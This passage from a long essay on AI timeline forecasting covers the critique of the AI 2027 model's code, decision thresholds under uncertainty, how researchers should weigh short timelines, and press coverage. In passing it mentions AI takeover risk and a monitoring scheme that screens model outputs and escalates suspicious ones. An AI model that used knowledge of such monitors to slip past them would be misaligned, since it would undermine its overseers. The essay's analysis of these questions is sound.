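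Even a critical response can help a forecast spread. A professor who publishes a rebuttal signals that the forecast is worth answering, and uses time that could have gone to harms AI is already causing. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry tried to keep. A researcher who thinks the race to build AGI is dangerous therefore has a reason not to publicise forecasts that it will soon be won.

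Finally, high stakes can make almost anything seem worth studying. In expected value, a one-in-a-million chance that eight billion people die is as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. Anyone can invent stories with stakes that large, and nobody has time to investigate them all.

### What one critic found in the AI 2027 model

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, also declined to engage at first, and recalls in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) being happy to dismiss *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail. But within weeks almost a million people had visited its website, and a video about it had millions of views. On 19 June 2025, eleven weeks after the scenario came out, titotal published a detailed examination of the code behind the scenario's dates.

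The code estimated when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started from METR's 80% time horizon, which was about 15 minutes at the time, and extended it to the horizon the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.

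They gave a probability of 40–45% to a curve on which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The time for *n* doublings is then:

*4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1*

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes no more than 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting length. We can see the effect by calculating how long AI would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year.

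| Starting horizon | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 103 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 219 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, lowering the starting point by a factor of 60 billion delays the milestone by only 11 months. A Reddit user ran the actual code with the 15-nanosecond start, and the most likely date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the code also included slower curves.

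As titotal accepts, an approximation can be useful even if it breaks down later. But a curve this strange needs strong evidence, and the forecasters had little. They hadn't even allowed for uncertainty about the 10%, although the forecast date depended heavily on that figure.

The critique found several other problems:

- The write-up called the model's other main curve exponential, but that curve also accelerated, because the code added a boost from AI helping with research.
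- If the code ran backwards in time, the boost implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.
- For the more complicated method, the write-up fitted a curve to scores on the RE-Bench research tasks. The simulation ignored this curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
- A graph that members of the group shared as the prediction of *AI 2027* didn't come from the model.

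The critique contained a mistake too. At first, titotal accused the group of leaving the chosen RE-Bench dates out of the write-up, but apologised because the dates were in a table.

titotal drew six curves to show how little anyone could conclude from METR's results. Each curve fitted the results under some plausible story, and titotal didn't endorse any of them.

| Assumption about the time horizon | Date if a superhuman coder needs six weeks | Date if it needs ten years |
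|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's inputs in the *AI 2027* model | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Events have since ruled out the two fastest curves. Naam's figure for the benchmark-based horizon of OpenAI's models in autumn 2026 was about nine hours, far short of six weeks. Nine hours is 36 times the 15 minutes of early 2025, or just over five doublings in about 19 months, one every 3.7 months. That is close to the curve on which the fast growth of 2024–25 continues. But a curve that levels off at ten hours could also have passed through nine, so the horizon data alone still aren't enough to distinguish those two curves.

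### What the authors changed

Lifland replied within days. He conceded several mistakes and announced that the group would pay titotal $500 for finding them. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't move the group's median much, but later added a note saying it might.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) reports that fixing one bug, in the boost from AI research, pushed the median forecast for a superhuman coder back by nine months. The group also corrected problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few small fixes of its own. With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections combined moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

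The group kept the accelerating curve. It admitted that it had explained the idea poorly, but said it should have given accelerating growth more weight than its original 45%. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This supports acceleration at some point, but doesn't show that it had already begun at a 15-minute horizon, or that 10% per doubling is the right amount. The group had said in its original write-up that it was unclear how much this argument proved about the next few years.

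The model that the group released in December 2025 put the superhuman coder as much as five years later than the old one. It gave only a 9% chance of one arriving by a date that the old model had considered as likely as not. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

- Two years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model had overlooked that software gets harder to improve, and its bug had exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help.
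- One year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- One year came from slower expected growth in companies' computing power and staff.
- One year came from new estimates of other inputs, including seven months because AI's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected.

So only a small part of the change came from new information about AI. Most of it came from thinking harder about how AI research works, which people could have done in April. The critique deserves credit for finding the bug and for persuading the group to test its model against the past, but the group does not credit it with the other large corrections.

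The new model kept the most disputed assumption, the accelerating curve. When Kokotajlo replaced it with steady doubling, the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034, though a faster doubling time of four months brought it back to 2030. A reader suggested that titotal examine the new model too, but titotal wasn't keen and wanted to see the group test it against real data first. The disagreement also became less important in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project added methods based on uplift and revenue, which don't use the time horizon.

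Correcting the mistakes improved the model's reasoning but didn't necessarily make it more accurate. The December version reduced the speedup from AI research before full automation. By November 2026, METR's estimate of that speedup at Anthropic was far higher than the group had expected from the revised model. If METR is right, the mistakes had partly offset another error in the old model.

### What happens to a forecast that nobody checks?

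*AI 2027* said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Some had seen only parts of it, and none seems to have caught the bug. Judging whether a story is plausible is different from checking about 300 lines of code. Even a suspicious reader of the code could miss a lot. *The practical value of flawed models* describes one who distrusted the accelerating curve and set its probability to about zero, but didn't notice how strange the curve was until the critique came out.

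The person who did notice had no special expertise in AI and worked on the critique in their spare time. Computational physicists, statisticians and economists often have the skills for this kind of check, but many of them think the subject is beneath them. Sarma and colleagues found that outside researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential forecasting models or look for coding errors. Such checks are routine in other fields where a wrong prediction could do serious harm.

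It would be unreasonable to ask every physicist to write a critique like this one, which grew almost as long as the write-up it examined. If a hundred people had repeated the work, most would have found the same errors. A field needs only a few competent people to check each influential forecast and publish what they find, but that check is lost when everyone assumes someone else has done it.

The risk that engaging with a forecast will give it standing depends on how many people have already heard of it. If a professor rebuts an unknown blogger's prediction of imminent AGI, the rebuttal may well bring the prediction more attention than it would otherwise get. But once *AI 2027* had reached the American vice president, experts could no longer keep it obscure by staying silent, and their silence only left its readers without their criticisms.

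Financial motives are a good reason to check a forecast closely, but they don't show what is wrong with it. Nobody could have found the bug by asking who profits from short timelines. Incentives can also favour long timelines. Critics told Taylor that she could have written an equally persuasive essay about that pressure, since researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding had reason to sound cautious. She agreed that some of it existed. Six years later, one participant in that discussion admitted to having badly underestimated AI's practical effects, and wrote that the enthusiasts of 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

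### Who is left to argue

When most experts decline to comment on a forecast, the ones who do comment are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 80 out of 100 statisticians would find a forecast somewhat overconfident and 20 would find it ridiculous. If only those with strong feelings write about it, readers will hear that statisticians find it ridiculous, and the forecasters can dismiss the criticism as hostility. Readers and forecasters will never see the moderate criticism, which might be the most useful.

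Forecasters are also a skewed sample, because someone who already suspects that AGI is near has much more reason to spend months building a model of it. Sceptics who decline to take part because the field consists of believers make the sample slightly more skewed.

Taking part doesn't guarantee a fair discussion, though. Marcus says that the podcasts which promoted *AI 2027* refused to let him give a rebuttal. People who join in may also absorb the views of those they talk to without learning much about AI. Tone also affects who listens. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal for the substance of the critique, but objects to the word "bad" in its title and says the critique sometimes asks for too close a match to past data. These problems are real, but they affect people who want to be heard, and a researcher can avoid most of them by checking one assumption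 and publishing a short note about it.

### Why sceptics should say what would change their minds

A sceptic who has never said what AI won't be able to do by a certain date can't be proved wrong or get credit for being right. The surveyed AI researchers who predicted that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem in the 2050s were far off, but because they had given a date, everyone could see the error and ask what caused it. Someone who had refused to answer the survey because they thought the question was silly would have learned nothing when the problem was solved.

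Refusing to give numbers can still be honest. titotal offered no alternative to the *AI 2027* model, arguing that precise forecasts would only make people overconfident and leave them unprepared for something stranger. A made-up number does look more solid than "I don't know", and people forget where it came from once it is on a graph.

Lifland answers that people can't avoid acting on some view of timelines. His example is deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is acting as if it were far away, while one who avoids all expensive commitments because the future is too uncertain is acting as if it might be close. Lifland thinks it is better to say something like "there's a 10% chance it happens while I'm studying" and see whether law school still makes sense.

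He also points out that "extreme uncertainty" can mean very different things. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years would give it a 0.3% chance of arriving in the next three. Someone just as unsure might give some weight to what AI companies expect and end up at 15%. Both would say they have no idea when AGI will come, but they should plan differently.

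A sceptic can be clear about this without giving a full probability curve. It is enough to say "less than 5% before 2030", or to say which result would surprise them most. titotal came close by stating confidently that AI research won't keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, a claim that future evidence can count for or against.

### If the forecast is right

The most serious loss is preparation time. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government can't wait until the jobs have gone to start. The same is true of hiring people who can test advanced AI systems. If a three-year forecast was right, a university department that refused to discuss it for two years would have only one year left to prepare.

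This argument works only if there is something useful to do. Reading forecasts isn't preparation, and a badly designed response can do harm. Sarma and colleagues list the risks of acting too early, such as rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't, and research that nobody pursues. People tend to overlook these harms because nobody can point to an invention that was never made.

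Preparing for short timelines can also help with present harms, because a team that can test AI systems thoroughly can look for today's faults as well as future dangers. But a grant committee with money for only one project will sometimes have to choose between the two aims. Whether it should choose the short-timeline project depends on how likely the forecast is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

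### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the possibility of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements about this risk. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

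For a forecast, the two possible mistakes are to ignore it when it is right and to prepare for it when it is wrong. Suppose the first costs nine times as much as the second, and call the cost of preparing for nothing 1. If the forecast has a probability of *p*, then:

*expected cost of ignoring it = 9 × p*

*expected cost of preparing = 1 × (1 − p)*

The two are equal when *p* is 10%. Above that, preparing is better, even if the forecast is probably wrong.

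| Cost of wrongly ignoring ÷ cost of wrongly preparing | Probability above which to prepare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

The harm from wrongly ignoring a forecast should include only the losses that preparation would have prevented. If preparation could prevent only a third of all the losses, the nine falls to three and the threshold rises to 25%.

People who agree about the probability can therefore reasonably act differently. Erdil's 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years is enough for someone with a threshold of 10%, but not for someone who thinks acting too early would do half as much damage as acting too late. When corrections to the *AI 2027* model lowered its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30%, a person with a threshold of 50% should have stopped preparing, while a person with a threshold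 of 10% should have carried on.

Examining a forecast takes much less effort than preparing for it, so it can be worthwhile at a lower probability. Suppose preparing needlessly is a loss of 1 and being unprepared is a loss of 9, so that preparing is worthwhile above a probability of 10%. Someone who thinks a forecast is 8% likely to be right would then ignore it, with an expected loss of 0.72. Suppose also that a careful check has a one in four chance of raising the probability to 20% and a three in four chance of lowering it to 4%. At 20% the person would prepare, with an expected loss of 0.80, and at 4% they would ignore the forecast, with an expected loss of 0.36. The check therefore reduces the expected loss from 0.72 to an average of 0.47, before counting the effort of checking.

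The check saves 0.25, or a quarter of what needless preparation would waste. If that waste would be a year, it is worth spending up to three months on the check. The check has no such value for someone who would make the same decision whatever it showed, which is a legitimate reason to decline and a better one than the forecast's bad reputation.

### Why the stakes don't make a forecast more likely

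None of this is a reason to believe a forecast. Someone who prepares for a forecast they consider 12% likely still thinks there is an 88% chance it is wrong. The decision to prepare already weighs the probability along with the stakes, so raising the probability because the stakes are high would count the stakes twice. If the threshold for preparing were 10%, someone who thought a forecast was 5% likely but called it 15% to be on the safe side would prepare by mistake.

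If researchers' thresholds for acting on a forecast also determined whether they believed it, they could end up considering the same forecast both true and false. For example, a researcher might have a threshold of 5% for reading about a forecast and 40% for changing jobs because of it. A forecast with a probability of 20% would meet the first threshold but not the second.

In a related reply to Rudner in 1956, Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the claim that the probability is 20%, and needs enough evidence for that claim too.

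Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that the problem starts even earlier. She described pathologists who counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the toxic chemical dioxin. A pathologist has to decide whether a borderline slide shows a tumour, and that decision makes either false positives or false negatives more likely. Douglas thinks values may influence how much evidence a scientist requires, but must never take the place of evidence.

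Forecasters make choices like this all the time. *AI 2027* left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of an early graph because the group considered their time horizons too short to be meaningful. The critic titotal objected that the curve fits less well when they are included. Either choice may be defensible, but readers can allow for it only if the forecaster discloses it.

### Where the threshold breaks down

If the loss from ignoring a danger could be a million times the loss from preparing for it, the same formula justifies acting on a probability of about one in a million. This invites the objection that huge stakes could justify studying anything, which the formula gives us no way to answer. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can raise the reward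 until the formula favors handing over the wallet.

One problem is that nobody can estimate probabilities this small. If someone calculates a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the method is wrong, the overall probability depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster is if the method is wrong. Another problem is that preparing for a disaster may also have a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, for example by starting an arms race. A calculation that leaves out such possibilities will favour whichever danger someone happened to think of. When the probabilities are this small, it makes more sense to ask whether there is specific evidence for a danger, and to limit the time spent on dangers without it.

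The objection may be fair when someone says that even a tiny chance of human extinction justifies any amount of work on AI. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 0.12%. But the objection doesn't apply to forecasts of fast AI progress in the next few years, since even Erdil's lowest figure for an intelligence explosion is 10%.

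## How far should a short timeline change what researchers work on?

A researcher who thinks a short timeline is worth preparing for still has to choose a project. Some work is useful only if it is finished before AI transforms the world, but the quickest projects are often poor choices if there turns out to be more time.

Anyone who plans only for the most likely year will probably be wrong when the forecast is broad. On Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the chance of being wrong was more than four in five. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought applies the same reasoning to presidential terms. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one on Kokotajlo's forecast, would be unprepared if AI came sooner and would waste the extra time if it came later.

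### Probability times leverage

A planner also needs to estimate leverage, which is how much difference a piece of work would make if a given timeline were right. The planner can then value a project by multiplying its leverage under each timeline by that timeline's probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a researcher can either build a monitoring tool for today's AI models or start a long theoretical project. The values in this table are invented.

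| Project | Value if timelines are short | Value if timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 3 | 0.5 |
| Theoretical project | 0.2 | 1.5 |

If the chance of a short timeline is *p*, then:

*value of the tool = 3p + 0.5 × (1 − p)*

*value of the theory = 0.2p + 1.5 × (1 − p)*

The tool and the theory are worth the same when *p*, the probability of a short timeline, is about 26%. At 20%, the tool is worth 1.00 and the theory 1.24, so the researcher should choose the theory. At 30%, the tool is worth 1.25 and the theory 1.11, so the researcher should choose the tool, even though a long timeline is more than twice as likely as a short one.

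Near the break-even point, though, a wrong choice loses little value. A researcher who is already working on the theory and whose estimate rises from 20% to 30% would gain about 13% by switching to the tool. Over a year's work, a switch that takes more than about six weeks would cancel that gain. At 60%, the tool is worth 2.00 and the theory only 0.72, so switching would be better even if it took half the year.

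The guesses about leverage matter as much as the forecast. If the tool were worth 2 instead of 3 in a short timeline, the break-even point would rise from 26% to 36%.

Leverage also falls as the deadline gets closer. A newcomer who starts in January 2027 and needs six months to learn the subject will have lost half of that year. If this halves the tool's value in a short timeline to 1.5, the break-even point rises to 43%. So even when news makes a short timeline more probable, someone starting from scratch may still do better to plan for a longer one.

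### Why a field should divide its effort

If everyone in a field used these numbers and agreed on a 30% chance, they would all build monitoring tools, and nobody would prepare for the other 70%. The calculation works for one person but not for a whole field, because the first researcher on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, models this for problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. He assumes that each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The value of one more researcher is then proportional to:

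*probability that we will face the problem ÷ total effort it will receive*

A field does best when adding one more researcher has the same expected value for both problems, since otherwise it could gain by moving someone from one to the other. With 100 researchers and a 30% chance of a short timeline, 30 should work on the short-timeline problem and 70 on the long-timeline one.

But if timelines are long, more people will join later. Suppose they will add as much effort to the long-timeline problem as 200 of today's researchers. The best split today is then 90 researchers on the short-timeline problem and 10 on the long-timeline one. Only people working now can help if AI comes soon, which is the main reason to give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify.

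The argument assumes that today's work doesn't affect how many people join later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes the opposite extreme, that effort on a problem grows in proportion to the work already done on it. Early work on the long-timeline problem then has many years to attract more effort.

He filled in both models with median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, counting AI within 20 years as "soon". Extra work on the earlier problem came out 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the later one in the first model, but only 0.66 times as valuable in the second. The individual estimates also varied a lot, with guesses about how many times more effort the later problem would receive ranging from 1.4 to 30.

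Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

### Does work on short timelines count for more?

Ryan Greenblatt thinks most people who work on AI risk should focus on short timelines. He accepts the argument from neglect and adds that short timelines are riskier, so good work can reduce the danger more. They are also easier to plan for, because the leading companies, the technical methods and the politicians in charge will probably be much the same as today. He expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if there is more time, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if there is less.

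A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier uses Greenblatt's views to work through a career decision. Someone who wants to influence AI policy could start work in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

If the person plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the two options come out equal. Starting now gives seven years of work, while taking the degree gives five years that are each worth 1.4 years without it, which is also seven.

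The post then replaces the date with Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Counting only the years up to 2036, someone who starts now is working when 60% of all these decisions are made. Someone who gets the degree first is working for only 45% of them but is 1.4 times as effective, which is equivalent to 63%.

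The last step weights each period by how valuable work done then would be. Compared with work in 2029–2036, the post counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable and work after 2036 as a third as valuable. This puts 44% of the total weight before 2029, when the student would be in class.

| How the person weighs the years up to 2036 | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Years before a single date | 7 | 7 |
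| Importance of the decisions | 60 | 63 |
| Importance and leverage | 87 | 61 |

The result depends almost entirely on the leverage figures, which have little evidence to support them. The degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as valuable as work in the eight years after it. The factor of three comes from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post's author says the factor may be totally wrong.

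In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question whether the factor should be above 1. They compare futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They agree that a short timeline is riskier and more neglected, but argue that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, which may depend on when AI arrives. They think a handful of people are more likely to seize power if it arrives in 2027, but that extreme concentration of power is also made more likely by a 2045 arrival, because China is more likely to be leading AI development by then.

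Taylor and MacAskill both put the value of the future highest in the 2035 scenario. Taylor's figure was 29% higher than for the 2027 scenario, and MacAskill's was 54% higher. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Taylor and MacAskill think researchers and policymakers who already know the field should focus on short timelines, because they can plausibly do useful work soon. They advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well until there are enough trained people to hire. Some people work on making the future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing coups that use AI. Forethought tentatively advises them to plan for timelines of ten years or more, because their work helps only if humanity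 avoids a takeover, which is more likely when there is longer to prepare.

The percentages are very rough. Taylor put one input, the chance that people with good enough values end up with influence, at 57% for the 2027 scenario, while MacAskill put it at 16%. They also write that 2027 might have ranked highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their note gives a good reason not to assume that short timelines have more leverage, but it doesn't show that they have less.

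Ord's case for long projects relies on fewer guesses. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, with a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who puts that chance at 50% should still write the book if, with enough time, it would do more than twice as much good as their best quick project.

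In the Forethought essay, Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. His examples of long projects that succeeded include Giving What We Can, a charity he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give more, which more than 10,000 people have joined. The examples show how much a long project can achieve, but he chose them with hindsight, from years in which transformative AI did not arrive, so they don't show how often long projects succeed.

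Ord and Greenblatt are partly talking about different people. Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for AI arriving soon, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it. Some of the remaining disagreement is about dates. According to Multiplier, Greenblatt forecasts a roughly 50% chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031, while Ord gave transformative AI a 20% chance over about the same period.

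### Do timelines matter to a good plan?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people should spend far less time on timelines. They argue that the danger has for years been close enough to justify action, and that a pause would be worth having whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2035. They also say a plan that changes with every new forecast was too fragile. They have seen people abandon promising projects that would have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out worse.

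They are right about plans that do well in every plausible future, and the break-even example supports their complaint about frequent switching. But a campaign for a pause also has to make choices that depend on timelines, such as whether to spend its money on protests this spring or on building an organisation that will be influential in five years.

A timeline forecast matters a lot to someone deciding whether to start a doctorate. On Greenblatt's forecast, AI research would probably be fully automated before a student who started in autumn 2027 graduated in 2032. Someone who could do useful safety work now would need a good reason to start a doctorate. One might be that they could do the same work during it, since many students produce research from early on.

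The forecast matters less to a student who has already started and is choosing what to learn. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, Andrews (2026) tells his doctoral students in economics at MIT that if AI becomes better than people at all intellectual tasks, almost any skill they learn now will have a low return, so that possibility shouldn't much affect which skills they choose. He advises them to think more about a future in which AI is excellent at coding, writing and proofs but poor at judgement and at choosing problems, because being good at those last two would then be valuable.

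This works for students who mainly want a good career. Students who want to influence how AI develops should give the extreme case more weight, because what they do before AI reaches that level may matter more than anything they do later. Andrews deliberately leaves open whether students should stay in their programmes.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that founding a new research field can still be worthwhile on a short timeline, even though fields take a decade or more to mature. He expects AI to take over much of the research on AI safety, and thinks an unfinished theory would give people something specific to ask the AI to complete. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. His main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions.

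Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the *AI 2027* timeline model, replied that this would change what the founders of a field should do. If the companies that control the AIs doing research don't take the field seriously, they won't assign those AIs to it. The founders should therefore work on the field's credibility now and leave projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. Another commenter objected that the AI might not be trustworthy enough to do the research.

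A third commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines would still cut the value of such work about tenfold. If so, a new field worth 10 with enough time would be worth 1 without it. At even odds, its expected value is 5.5, which is more than that of a quick project worth 3 in either case. A field worth 4 with enough time would have an expected value of only 2.2, which is less than the quick project's. On these numbers, a researcher who sees a 50% chance of a short timeline should still choose an exceptional new field over the quick project, but not an ordinary one.

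Timelines hardly affect whether someone should develop a safety measure for next year's models, because those models will need it whether transformative AI is two years away or twenty. Timelines matter more to the choice between a rough measure that is ready in three months and a more reliable one that takes three years.

### "Anytime" safety at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has mostly chosen measures that will be ready sooner. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks will exist by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put in place quickly whenever they needed it.

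This means favouring measures that fit the way companies already train and run their models. For example, a system that is cheap to run can check everything a model produces and send only the most suspicious cases for more expensive review. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but Shah and colleagues doubt that these will be ready in time.

An anytime plan protects against a wrong date better than against a wrong guess about the technology, because it relies on developers continuing to build AI in roughly the current way. If current methods stop producing progress, much of the safety research will become less relevant, but the danger will also shrink. If a different method replaces them, Shah and colleagues expect that many of their plans will no longer fit and they will have to rethink the approach.

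The longer AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is to work differently from today's systems. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before his essay. A field that did only anytime work would be badly prepared for AI that arrived late and worked differently.

Theoretical research can fill some of that gap, and a short timeline doesn't have to rule it out. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, yet his main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's safety methods fail completely.

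### Deciding in advance when to change course

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to put most of their effort into things that will be useful whenever AI arrives, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, so officials should say which timeline they are assuming and decide what would make them reconsider.

The report gives two examples of such triggers. One is AI completing multi-week software projects without human help, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean plans based on longer timelines need revising.

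Both triggers could be close. Naam puts the benchmark horizon of OpenAI's models at nine hours. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take just over three more doublings, or about 11 months at the recent rate. By Anthropic's count, Claude was already doing a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish in August, though under human supervision. An organisation that waits for a trigger before it writes a contingency plan may have very little time to carry it out.

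Sarma and colleagues nonetheless warn against letting triggers set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance and tend to argue about what it means once AI crosses it. Outsiders also can't easily see what share of a company's research AI has automated, so the report urges AI companies to measure it in a standard way.

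Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines when preparing for dangerous capabilities, because an unexpected capability could do far more harm than building testing facilities too early. They think governments can wait for measurable effects on employment before adopting jobs policies, as long as they build the means to respond beforehand.

An individual researcher can use triggers too. Someone whose break-even point is 26% could write down which results would raise their estimate well above it, and continue their current work unless those results appear. This would have prevented a lot of disruption in 2026, when forecasts changed often.

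### If 2027 is decisive, and if it isn't

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan made now is bad if it assumes that the crucial events will happen after 2027, or if it assumes that they will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. He wants more time because he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

Few single projects pass this test. A five-year theoretical project fails the first part, and a campaign that spends all its money by next December fails the second. But a research group can pass by doing both kinds of work, and an individual can look for a long project that produces something useful in its first few months. Not every project should have to pass, because the field would then lose the long projects that Ord defends.

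Some people now recommend focusing much more on 2027. In October, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours (2026) urged staff at AI companies to check whether their current project was still their best chance to delay runaway AI progress or make it safer, and to move immediately if it wasn't. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, goes further and asks listeners in other fields, including people who save children's lives, to switch to AI safety. She no longer hedges when people ask her about this, though she grants that there may be more time.

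Her argument is mostly about how likely and how bad a disaster is, and less about how much a particular listener could do to prevent one. An experienced programmer or political organiser might be useful by spring, so a high chance that 2027 is decisive gives them a strong reason to switch. Someone who would need two years of training can't affect what happens in 2027 through that work, however likely a disaster is. Whether they should retrain depends on how much they could contribute if AI takes longer.

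## How should short timelines be discussed in public?

Forecasters who stop hedging, as Rodriguez has, may get more attention, but people can later hold them to a date that was never certain. This happened with *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors built around the year they thought most likely. Many people took it for a firm prediction, and within eight months a prominent critic had announced its postponement.

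### How the public heard *AI 2027*

The front page of AI 2027 included warnings. A footnote gave median forecasts somewhat later than 2027, and Kokotajlo and colleagues invited readers to argue with them and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But they also wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, and they put the year in the title.

Scott Alexander, a co-author, introduced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Six weeks after the launch, the New York Times published Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo about the scenario, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, with a blunter headline, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

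In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Marcus said the doomsday scenario had "officially been postponed", and that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, had also noticed and was angry about having been misled. Marcus then firmly predicted that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, and said it never had been. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo still gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving before that term ended.

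Newspapers reported another delay in January 2026, after the group released its new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner carried a Guardian story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The headline was about human extinction, but the first sentence was about Kokotajlo's changed estimate of when AI could code on its own. Antena 3 announced in the headline of its Romanian version, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, that the end would come later. Readers learned only further down that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that the new forecast gave no date for humanity's destruction.

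The AI Futures Project replied the same month. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that some newspapers implied the authors had been confident about 2027, and that several compared the earlier forecast's most likely year with a new figure based on median inputs. Journalists had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they were based on Lifland's more cautious inputs. Comparing the newspapers' 2034 date for superintelligence with the year in the title *AI 2027* gave a slip of seven years, whereas Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

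### Who was responsible?

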